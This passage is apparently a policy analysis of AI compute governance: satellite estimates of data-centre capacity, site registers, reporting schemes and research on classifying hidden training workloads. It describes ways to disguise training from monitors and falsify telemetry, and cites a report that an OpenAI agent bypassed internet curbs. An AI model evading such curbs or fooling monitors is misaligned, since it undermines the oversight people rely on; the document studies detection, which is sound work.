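At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Using its model, it estimated their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that Google's facilities need at most 1.2 times as much power as their computers, so the computers in that building should be able to draw between 175 and 210 megawatts.

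The third step converts IT power into a number of chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as memory and ordinary processors, and IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the two together multiply a chip's rated power by 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts of IT power. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it uses estimates of chip purchases and an assumed delay of three months to infer what the owner was probably installing at the time. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it would assume B200s.

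Finally, Epoch AI uses the chips' 8-bit peak speed to convert their number into H100-equivalents.

A building in southern Norway used by the cloud company CoreWeave makes a convenient example of the last two steps, because Epoch AI took its 42 megawatts from company announcements and did not need the cooling model. The published results imply 1,200 watts and 5 × 10^15 operations per second for each B200:

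42,000,000 watts ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 20,100 chips

20,100 × 5 × 10^15 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,800 H100-equivalents

Globaia's copy of the data lists 20,096 chips and 50,773 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation the site could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, so it is well above a threshold of 16,200 H100-equivalents. It exceeds the 2023 US order's threshold of 50,500 by less than 1 per cent. If the announced 42 megawatts included cooling, and the whole facility used 1.4 times its IT power, the estimate would fall to about 36,300 H100-equivalents.

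### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time, so a site it puts at 20 megawatts probably has between 14 and 28. This uncertainty doesn't affect whether Colossus 2 belongs on a list of sites above the threshold, but it can for a site close to the threshold.

The Omaha site was one of two for which Epoch AI obtained the actual cooling capacity. A permit lists 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which by the industry's usual conversions comes to about 212 megawatts, less than 1 per cent above the model's estimate of 210.5. At sites where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. These checks are slightly weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than they appear, because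 Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the reference data, and the errors were larger before the adjustment. According to manufacturers' specifications, actual cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice what the model predicts.

For large sites there is often enough evidence to compare several estimates. Six sources on the Stargate data centre in Abilene give between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, including cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The site has eight buildings, so the total is about 1,180 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives 824 megawatts of IT power, which is consistent with this total if the whole facility uses about 1.4 times as much power as the IT equipment.

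The model gives badly wrong estimates if someone misidentifies the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated that one building used 1.5 gigawatts. It noticed the error because a building of that size could not plausibly use so much power. A mistake that only doubled the estimate would be easier to miss. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

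Chip type can affect an estimate of a site's computing speed more than any error in the power estimate. The Zhangbei site has 169 megawatts, four times as much as the Norwegian building, but Epoch AI estimates its capacity at only 31,900 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that Alibaba installed H20s, slower chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. With B200s, the same power would support about 204,000 H100-equivalents. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz rightly argued in late 2024 that the number and type of chips are hard to establish from satellite images. Images can show that a large AI site exists and roughly how much power it has, but an official needs sales records or a declaration to convert that power figure confidently into computing speed.

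### The largest sites, and how many are missing

These were the five AI data centres with the most computing capacity at the end of November 2026, according to Epoch AI, along with the two Chinese sites for comparison:

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX's AI subsidiary | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
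| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | 169 | 31,900 | 190 |

The figures change quickly. On 27 November Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, and by 30 November it had raised both by about a third.

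Epoch AI's data-centre database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, when it launched on 4 November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that these sites held about 15 per cent of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered to customers by then. Coverage had reached 44 per cent across 86 sites by 16 September 2026, and 46 per cent on 3 December. The last figure has a wide 90 per cent interval, from 30 to 79 per cent, partly because nobody outside the industry knows exactly how many chips exist.

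Epoch AI did not look for most of the AI computing that is missing from its database. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the database normally includes a site only if it will reach about 100 megawatts at its full planned size, with a lower bar outside the United States, and excludes most sites that opened before 2024. A hundred megawatts of B200s is about 121,000 H100-equivalents, more than seven times the 90-day threshold of 16,200. The database is therefore evidence that a small research organisation can locate nearly half of the world's AI computing from mostly public sources, but not of how many sites of 20,000 H100-equivalents a determined government would find.

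This also limits how well anyone can count the sites above a given threshold. Globaia's copy of the database, from 4 September 2026, appears to list the sites in order of size, counting planned buildings. If so, only one tracked site will be below 16,200 H100-equivalents when complete, and only five will be below either the 48,700 needed for 10^26 FLOP in 30 days or the order's 50,500. The database had 86 sites that month, so about 85 would be above the lowest threshold and about 80 above the other two. The two counts are so close because Epoch AI leaves out most smaller sites, and there may be a great many of those between 16,200 and 50,000 H100-equivalents.

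World computing capacity still limits how many sites can be above the threshold, and that limit has risen since January. Globaia estimates that the tracked sites had nearly 14 million H100-equivalents at the start of September. If that was 44 per cent of the world total, the total was around 30 million, enough for at most about 590 sites at the order's threshold or 1,850 sites with 16,200 H100-equivalents each.

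### Huawei's site at Horinger

Ben Cottier's Epoch AI study of Huawei's Horinger data centre, published on 6 November 2026, is a good test of these methods in a country where foreign officials can't rely on declarations. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the study estimates the site's capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. This is consistent with 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger and the 1,112,000 that Epoch AI then gave for Colossus 2. Using the later figure for Colossus 2 would lower the share to 5.5 per cent.

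Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that images show builders clearing three zones from October 2023. Two later received enough cooling equipment for AI chips, but the northern zone did not, so Epoch AI leaves it out. The first building was complete by June 2025, with coloured streaks over some of its fans. In March 2026 a second building had cooling towers but no visible water vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully operational. By May there were streaks over its fans and cars parked in front. A third building was running by August.

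The images cannot show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI combines them with company disclosures and information about chip availability to estimate that the site uses two older Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B and 910C. It also lowers its capacity estimate for each building to match a reported rack occupancy of about 76 per cent for the surrounding development area. If Huawei's own racks were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

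Horinger has 18 per cent of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI then gave for Colossus 2, the world's largest site, but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, because Horinger's Huawei chips do less arithmetic per watt. An official who compared the two sites by power would overestimate Horinger's relative computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half. Horinger's capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents is still five times a sensible threshold. On paper, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

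One site is weak evidence of China's total computing capacity. DeepSeek's planned data centre would add nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents if its chips are as fast as Epoch AI assumes for the same chip model at Horinger. Those chips would fill only part of the planned space.

### Where outside detection weakens

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size needs large cooling equipment but may occupy only 2,000 square metres, and big cooling towers are unusual on such a small building. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt one fits in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive outside.

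The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single test, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Those four were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that an intelligence agency, or someone putting in more effort, might find smaller data centres. They also don't report a rate of false alarms. In a search of a whole country, even a low rate would produce thousands of buildings to check.

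The power a site needs to reach a threshold depends on its chips. This table converts the thresholds into IT power, using Epoch AI's figures for three sites with different hardware:

| Threshold in H100-equivalents | Mixed Nvidia chips (Colossus 1) | B200s (CoreWeave, Norway) | Huawei chips (Horinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,700 (10^26 FLOP in 30 days) | 60 MW | 40 MW | 102 MW |
| 16,200 (10^26 FLOP in 90 days) | 20 MW | 13 MW | 34 MW |
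| 5,600 (10^26 FLOP in 8.6 months) | 7 MW | 5 MW | 12 MW |
| 758 (November 2026 US rule) | 0.9 MW | 0.6 MW | 1.6 MW |
| 16 (draft treaty) | 0.02 MW | 0.01 MW | 0.03 MW |

Satellites can easily find sites at the 30-day threshold, whichever chips they use. They can also find sites at the 90-day threshold, but the margin is small with B200s, and a chip that did twice as much arithmetic per watt would bring that threshold below 7 megawatts. With Nvidia chips, the cautious threshold of 5,600 falls in the range that Clymer's test did not cover. Satellites are unlikely to find sites at the two lowest thresholds.

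The number of data centres to check above 10 megawatts is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 worldwide (a 70 per cent interval), most of which presumably had few AI chips. The estimate probably omits some company-owned and Chinese sites, and it predates most of the recent construction. Pilz and Heim estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts.

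All these figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten think concealment could prevent even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents from being found. An authority that sets its threshold at 5,600 will have to find the smaller sites mainly through declarations, permits and sales records, and use satellite images to check addresses it already has.

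## Deciding what operators report and who may see it

Officials will learn about many smaller sites only from what operators declare, so they should decide how they would use the answers before they write the reporting form. They could collect a lot of data and still lack what they need. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) already requires operators to report 24 performance indicators for each data centre, but these don't show whether the site has any AI chips.

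### What officials would do with a register

With a register, a government could learn about large training capacity before anyone has used it to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that governments used to learn of new frontier models only when companies announced them or chose to give notice. Data centres give more warning because they take a long time to build. At Horinger, Huawei's builders took about twenty months from clearing the land to finishing the first building. Officials would need each site's location, owner and operator, the type and number of its chips, its IT power, and the dates of planned additions. Quarterly reports covering the next six months, as BIS proposed in 2024, would be frequent enough.

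Officials could also use the register to choose a few sites for inspections and strict security rules. Belfield describes a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, and wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs. The top levels are meant to withstand attacks by states. A government would want those levels at sites that hold a frontier model's parameters, but has less reason to require them at every site with 16,200 H100-equivalents. It has to know each site's customers as well as its chips to tell which sites hold such parameters. Inspectors would also want to know which other sites have a fast link to a protected site, since an intruder might get in through a less secure one.

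If someone steals a model, or a model starts doing damage, officials will need a current telephone number, at the operator and at each large customer, for a person who can disconnect the machines. Investigators will later want to know who was using the site at the time, so the register should keep its old entries. Epoch AI does this in its database of chip clusters. When a cluster changes substantially, it creates a new record and links it to the old one. Officials could use dated entries to work out what capacity a developer had while it was training a particular model.

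Operators' reports could also help a government check whether a developer has paused training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September the company said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with inference in which they use tools. To check these pauses, a government would need a list of every site where OpenAI uses chips. A list of chip owners wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI rents most of its hardware, including the chips at Abilene, which belong to Oracle. The list would also have to be recent, because a two-week pause can begin and end between two quarterly reports.

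| Use | Fields needed | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of capacity before a model exists | Location, owner, operator, chip types and numbers, IT power, planned additions | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |
| Choose sites for inspection and security rules | The same, plus fast links to other sites and large customers | Every quarter |
| Respond to an incident | Emergency contacts at the operator and large customers | Within a day of a change |
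| Check a developer's pause | Every site the developer uses, its chips at each, and the links between them | Within a week of a large change |

The law has to say which customers are large enough to name. A fixed amount of capacity is a better threshold than a share of the site's capacity, because even a small share of a very large site can be a lot of computing power. A tenth of Colossus 2 is about 147,500 H100-equivalents, nine times the 16,200 a developer needs for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The fixed amount should be well below 16,200, because a developer can rent from several operators. If operators had to name every customer with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, a developer that wanted 16,200 without appearing in the register would have to spread them across at least 17 sites.

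### What existing schemes collect

Most reporting schemes for data centres were created out of concern about electricity and water use. The EU regulation covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, which is enough for about 400 H100-equivalents with Colossus 1's mix of chips, or 600 with B200s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a site of that size would take about seven to ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is far lower than a register of frontier training sites needs.

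Operators report each site's owner, operator, municipality, IT power, floor area, and energy and water use. They also report server capacity, but the regulation measures it with a benchmark for ordinary processors, which appears to provide little information about AI chips. The regulation has no field for customers or AI use.

National governments can see all the data for sites on their territory, so an official could still use the IT power figure to list sites above 13 megawatts, the power needed to run B200s equivalent to 16,200 H100s. The official could then ask those sites' operators about AI chips. The regulation doesn't say whether an energy ministry may pass the data on for this purpose.

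The annual timetable is a bigger problem. Operators report by 15 May on the previous calendar year. If Colossus 1 had been in the EU, the first report on it since Anthropic took it over in May 2026 would be due in May 2027. If a site's IT power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. For a site that had 10 megawatts until the end of November and 40 in December, the operator would report 12.5, just below the official's 13.

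The Commission proposed changes on 21 September 2026, summarised in The National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The 500-kilowatt threshold would stay, and each site would get a public label grading its energy and water efficiency. Operators would no longer report data traffic, though those figures might have helped a little to distinguish a site that serves the public from one that mostly trains models. Operators could choose to submit projections for sites under development. The Parliament and the Council had two months to object. According to The Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026), the first labels are expected from 15 August 2027.

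In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act (H.R. 9183) would require annual reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. The bill covers any facility or "connected group" above 50 megawatts that houses infrastructure for AI training, inference or deployment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Fifty megawatts can power about 29,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the chips and on whether the figure includes cooling. This is close to a sensible threshold for a 30-day training run.

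The bill would thus produce a list of large AI sites as a side effect. But its reports are about environmental impacts, and it would cover sites that only run models as well as those that train them. An operator that failed to report would first get a chance to comply, and the agency could fine it once the report was six months late. The bill gives the agency no extra money. The bill has been in committee since June 2026, and its chances may improve when Democrats take over the House in January.

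Malaysia's plan comes closest to what an AI register needs. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the GPU disclosure will cover only those under US export controls. The ministry also plans to collect information about customers. The government expects to put a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

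If operators report how many GPUs they import, they should also report the type, because ten thousand H100s are below a threshold of 16,200 H100-equivalents, while ten thousand B200s come to about 25,000. A literal reading of "GPU" in the law could leave out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The number of chips imported can also differ from the number installed, because an operator can move or resell chips.

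| Scheme | Threshold | Chips | Customers | Frequency | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | 500 kW of IT power | No AI chips | No | Yearly | In force, changes proposed |
| H.R. 9183 | 50 MW | Not specified | Not specified | Yearly | In committee |
| Malaysian disclosure | None announced | Number of imported GPUs under US controls | Planned | "Ongoing" for customers | Bill expected in 2027 |

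### Why an operator may not know its customers

In November 2026 Johari said his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that this was understandable, because nobody had required operators to disclose them and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

Some operators may not have the information. In a colocation data centre, the operator sells space, power, cooling and network access, and each customer installs and manages its own servers. The operator knows how much electricity a customer draws but has no reason to know what the servers do or who logs in to them. If the customer is a cloud company, it rents the servers to its own customers, who may use them to build services for someone else. The EU regulation distinguishes these sites from "co-hosting" data centres, where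 the operator also provides the servers and so at least knows whose account it is billing.

The EU regulation allows colocation operators to collect figures from their customers anonymously. That is sensible for adding up a building's energy use, but it leaves out the customers' identities, which an AI register is meant to record.

A register can require each company to identify only its direct customers. The colocation operator would report which companies own the servers and how much power each company uses, and those companies would name their own large customers. The authority would then link the reports. Some companies will already have this information because of the customer checks in the November 2026 US rule. A developer can still hide its identity by renting through a shell company.

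### What compute providers could do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) would give most of this work to compute providers, the companies that make AI computing available to developers. It compares them to banks, which keep records, check identities and stop suspicious payments on the government's behalf. A developer with its own data centres would count as its own provider, so it couldn't avoid a provider's duties by saying it had no customers.

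Providers already keep the most important records, because they need to know who each customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long in order to bill it. Heim and colleagues therefore rate record keeping as highly feasible. They distinguish it from reporting. In many cases a provider would hand over its records only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, but a government might require it to report very large training runs without a request. In a register, the provider could report each large customer's name and capacity every quarter and keep the hourly records in case of an investigation.

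Heim and colleagues also want providers to verify what customers tell them. A provider would confirm the customer's identity and compare its declared work with the chips it actually used. It could also refuse access for a large training run until the customer proved that it had notified the government. Providers would have to use the same reporting format, because a developer could otherwise avoid notice by splitting a run between several of them. (The technical checks need more explanation than a reporting form does.)

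As securers, providers would protect models from theft with guards, access controls and up-to-date firmware. Heim and colleagues think ordinary measures are probably enough against opportunistic attackers but not against well-funded experts. Customers also have to take precautions, because a provider can't protect a model if a customer's employee gives away a password.

A provider could easily enforce rules by closing a customer's account, because it controls the machines. It could also take milder steps, such as reducing the number of chips or stopping a single job. Blocking one particular model is much harder, and Heim and colleagues judged it impossible at the time without looking at the customer's code or data.

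The weak point in the comparison with banks is that a large AI site may have only one important customer. SpaceX would lose the rent for all of Colossus 1 if it cut off Anthropic there. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and several providers train frontier models themselves. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such close ties complicate oversight. Providers are a good source of records, but an authority shouldn't rely on them to report violations by their best customers. It should compare what they declare with data on chip sales and power use.

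### Objections to reporting

Companies worry most about trade secrets. A competitor that knew a developer had rented 200,000 chips from next March could guess when the developer would release its next model. But the authority can keep such figures confidential, and it doesn't need to see any code, training data or model designs. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can determine how much computing a customer used, and whether it was for large-scale training, from mostly non-confidential information that they largely have already. Customers' names and future plans deserve more protection than the size of a large site, which Epoch AI can already estimate from permits and satellite images.

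A published list might also help a thief or saboteur choose a target. Hiding the address of a site that draws hundreds of megawatts would achieve little, as its neighbours know where it is. But an attacker can't easily find out which building holds which developer's model or how the sites are connected, so the authority should keep those details confidential. Since they would make the register itself worth stealing, the authority could reduce the damage from a leak by storing customer and network details separately from the list of sites.

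Belfield responds to the complaint about burden by noting that regulators can concentrate on five to ten very large companies, whose compliance costs would be small compared with the cost of training. This is a good answer for developers, but less so for operators whose sites only run chatbots or render films, since they would also have to report if they had enough chips. If the world has the equivalent of perhaps 30 million H100s, as many as 5,400 sites could reach the cautious threshold of 5,600 H100-equivalents, though the real number must be much lower.

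These operators need a short form, and a way to confirm in one line that nothing has changed. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*, found that only about 770 sites had reported to the EU scheme, 36 per cent of those that should have. The Commission considered 80 per cent of the data they sent reliable. Weak enforcement may explain some of this, but the combination of a low reporting threshold and 24 indicators probably contributed.

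The objection about state surveillance is harder to answer fully. Heim and colleagues accept that governments could misuse reporting powers, but reply that their proposals concern a few corporate customers with very large workloads, and that privacy law protects individuals more strictly than companies. Naming only customers who rent more than a fixed amount of computing capacity also helps. Renting 1,000 H100s costs about $66,000 a day at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour each, so private individuals would almost never appear in the register.

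A government could later lower the reporting minimum or start asking what customers compute. The law should therefore state what officials may use the register for, and require a warrant or similar order for more detailed information. The register should also cover only AI chips. The EU scheme covers all kinds of computing, including a bank's own servers, but doesn't record who uses a shared site. An AI register would record users, and doing that for every kind of server would be close to what critics fear.

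### Public, confidential or tiered access

The EU chose to keep figures for individual sites confidential. Schmidt and Joyner report that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, an industry association, both proposed the same confidentiality clause in early 2024, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission says that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. According to people familiar with its thinking, it feared operators would stop reporting if it published their figures.

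That fear may be justified, but most operators didn't report even when promised secrecy. The published totals suggest how much is missing. Data centres in the EU's database used 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026). The International Energy Agency estimates that all EU data centres used about 68 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The agency's figure may include sites below 500 kilowatts, but small sites are unlikely to account for the whole gap. Outsiders can't help find the missing sites because they can't see which ones have reported.

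Hale's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water and electricity they use* (2026) suggests that voluntary publication hasn't filled the gap. Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch newsroom, has filed a complaint that the EU's secrecy breaks the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. An AI register would probably face less difficulty over chips and customers than over electricity and water, because chips and customers are not obviously environmental information.

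Full publication can lead owners to disclose less. After reports that Chinese organisations had become less open because American think tanks were writing about them, Epoch AI hid the names of the Chinese clusters in its database of chip clusters and rounded their figures to one significant digit. It wanted to protect its public sources and make owners less likely to remove information. The rounding makes the data much less useful near a threshold, because a cluster listed with 20,000 chips could have anything from 15,000 to just under 25,000. Epoch AI still names Chinese sites such as Horinger in its separate database of data centres, so it evidently doesn't think every site needs this protection.

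Epoch AI depends on what owners choose to publish, whereas a government can require reports from sites on its own territory. Publication is therefore less likely to reduce what its officials know about domestic sites, but they may lose information about sites abroad if foreign owners respond by publishing less.

Tiered access avoids the worst problems of full publication and full secrecy. Epoch AI may give trusted researchers its full cluster data on request. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could see summary figures when they ask, while detailed records stay confidential unless an investigation or court case requires them. The EU's proposed labels go some way towards this. In the draft annexes that the European Commission (2026) circulated, each label gives the site's name, type, operator and location, while figures not on the label remain confidential.

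An AI register could divide its information in this way:

| Who has access | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The public | Name, operator, municipality and a broad range for the site's capacity |
| Approved researchers | Chip types and numbers and IT power, without customers |
| The authority | Everything operators report, including customers, links and planned additions |
| Investigators with a legal order | Providers' detailed records of a customer's use |

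With the public tier, a resident or journalist could notice that a large site was missing and tell the authority. Small countries would need to take some care with the capacity ranges. The EU publishes average efficiency figures for a size class only if it contains at least three data centres, so that nobody can work out one site's figures. A country with one or two frontier-scale sites could not publish even a national total for them without revealing roughly how large each one is.

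## Establishing what a site is training and which models came from it

Even with a register of this kind, officials couldn't tell whether Anthropic was training models at Colossus 1 or only serving them. When several customers share a site, its total capacity is even less useful for working out what any one of them is doing. Officials therefore need workload classification, which recognises training while it happens, and a record of model provenance, which connects a finished model to the site, developer and computation behind it. Researchers made a lot of progress on classification in 2026, but work on provenance still consists mostly of proposals and small prototypes.

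### How training differs from inference

Operators already hold much of the relevant data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers between October 2023 and February 2024 about what they record. Providers record the chip-hours they bill to each customer. They also measure power draw and the traffic between servers to keep their sites running, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are. They don't normally see a customer's code, data or settings. A customer can hardly alter the chip-hours it is billed for, but it could make its power draw or traffic look like something else, though this would probably slow its work.

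The simplest classification uses the bill alone. A customer that reserves tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them is more likely to be training a large model than one that reserves fifty. The number of chips and the hours billed also give an upper limit on the size of the training run.

Power use and network traffic are better evidence. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then all pause to exchange results about once a second. The site's power draw falls by around 30 per cent during each exchange. Inference chips don't all pause together, because requests arrive at random and servers queue them as they arrive. Training also takes more computation per token. The chips first run the text through the model, as they do in inference, and then work backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as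 the first pass. Power dips again briefly when they update the parameters, because this step mostly moves data in and out of memory. A training run also sends little data out of the building, whereas a chatbot sends answers to users all day.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use after the main training run, makes these differences much less clear. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing code, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to train on it, so generation makes up a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trains once on every token. Generation takes a larger share of the time, because chips generate text one token after another and spend much of that time waiting for data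 from memory. If utilisation is 5 per cent during generation and 40 per cent during training, the chips spend 73 per cent of their time generating.

If the developer puts generation on separate chips, most of the chips in the run will look from outside like an ordinary chatbot service. One remaining clue is that little of the generated text should leave the building, since it goes to the grader instead of to users. That clue disappears if the model is practising on real websites or the site also serves customers.

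### Tests on cooperative and uncooperative users

Until recently, researchers tested classifiers mostly on users who weren't disguising their workloads. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 classifier that reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of AI model, using data from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They warn that such test workloads are tidier than real ones and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated classification as ready for use where customers cooperate, but noted that nobody had systematically tested it against disguised workloads.

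Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine measurements every second that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their 1,404 runs covered nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, with up to eight chips at a time. The workloads included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

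They then spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier, for example by slowing training down, mixing it with inference or imitating other software. After each round they retrained the classifier on the new disguises. To measure how well it detected unfamiliar disguises, they also tested it on each family of disguises after training it only on the others. In the last round the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and detection became much less reliable. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide, and the classifier recognised at least 99.6 per cent of it. This is encouraging because every frontier run uses many chips.

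The weakness of this method is that the measurements come from software on the monitored machine, and whoever controls that software can falsify them. A provider can still use the measurements to monitor a customer that doesn't control the software, so SpaceX could in principle monitor Anthropic at Colossus 1. But a government couldn't trust the measurements to show what SpaceX's own developers were doing at Colossus 2, because SpaceX could falsify them.

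A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded its current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and tested their classifier on models it had not been trained on. They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. The classifier recognised three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but it recognised the fourth, a form of light fine-tuning hidden among inference, much less often. Adding a rule that detects the dip in current during a parameter update largely solved this. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a developer using them would need far more time or chips.

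*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests another approach, in which an inspector records a chip's power draw while checking the code to confirm that the chip is doing permitted work. Later the inspector only has to check that the power draw still looks like the recording. The inspector needs no examples of forbidden training, and an evader has to imitate one particular workload rather than just avoid looking like training.

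Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on one H200 running a very small language model. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training that he hid within declared inference, typically within three seconds. But the monitor relies on earlier recordings of the chip to set its alarm. When Kimpson mixed about 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of these recordings, the monitor missed one type of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chip does while they make the recordings. Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the monitor.

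A meter on the power supply of a whole site would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated such a meter and searched its readings for the rhythm of a large training run, even when the rhythm drifted. Two readings a second were enough. One method of disguising the rhythm hid the run in most five-minute periods, but the detector still recognised most runs over a full day. In a small training experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result. However, the study contains no measurements from a real data centre, and other regular loads could trigger the detector. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm altogether.

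| Test | Hardware | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models, up to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy | 95.2% on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% when the evader had studied the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% for the hardest disguise, at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 | 100% of five-second periods | At least 99.9% of five-second periods |
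| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated site | At least 96% of five-minute periods | 27% of five-minute periods for the hardest disguise, but 87% of runs after a day |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each test used different workloads and disguises. But they show that training is hard to hide from someone with trustworthy measurements, at least when it runs on a few chips.

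Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip had that rate, a frontier site with 16,200 H100s would produce about 44,000 false alarms a day. An inspector could ignore alarms from single chips and wait until hundreds went off together, as they should in a large training run, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only ordinary training and fine-tuning, as did Kimpson. Rahman and Tajdari don't list reinforcement learning among their workloads. The simulated site covers only training in which all the chips work in step. Until someone tests these classifiers on a large reinforcement-learning run, officials should take "no training detected" to mean only "no conventional training detected".

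### Keeping a training record

Even a perfect classifier would show only that a customer was training something. To find out what, officials need a record that the developer makes during the run and someone else can check. Yonadav Shavit described a detailed scheme for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a Google DeepMind language model.

Before the run starts, the developer fixes the code, the settings and the order of the training data, and calculates a hash of each file, which is a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The developer can therefore give the hashes to an authority without revealing what the files contain, and can't swap the files later without the authority noticing.

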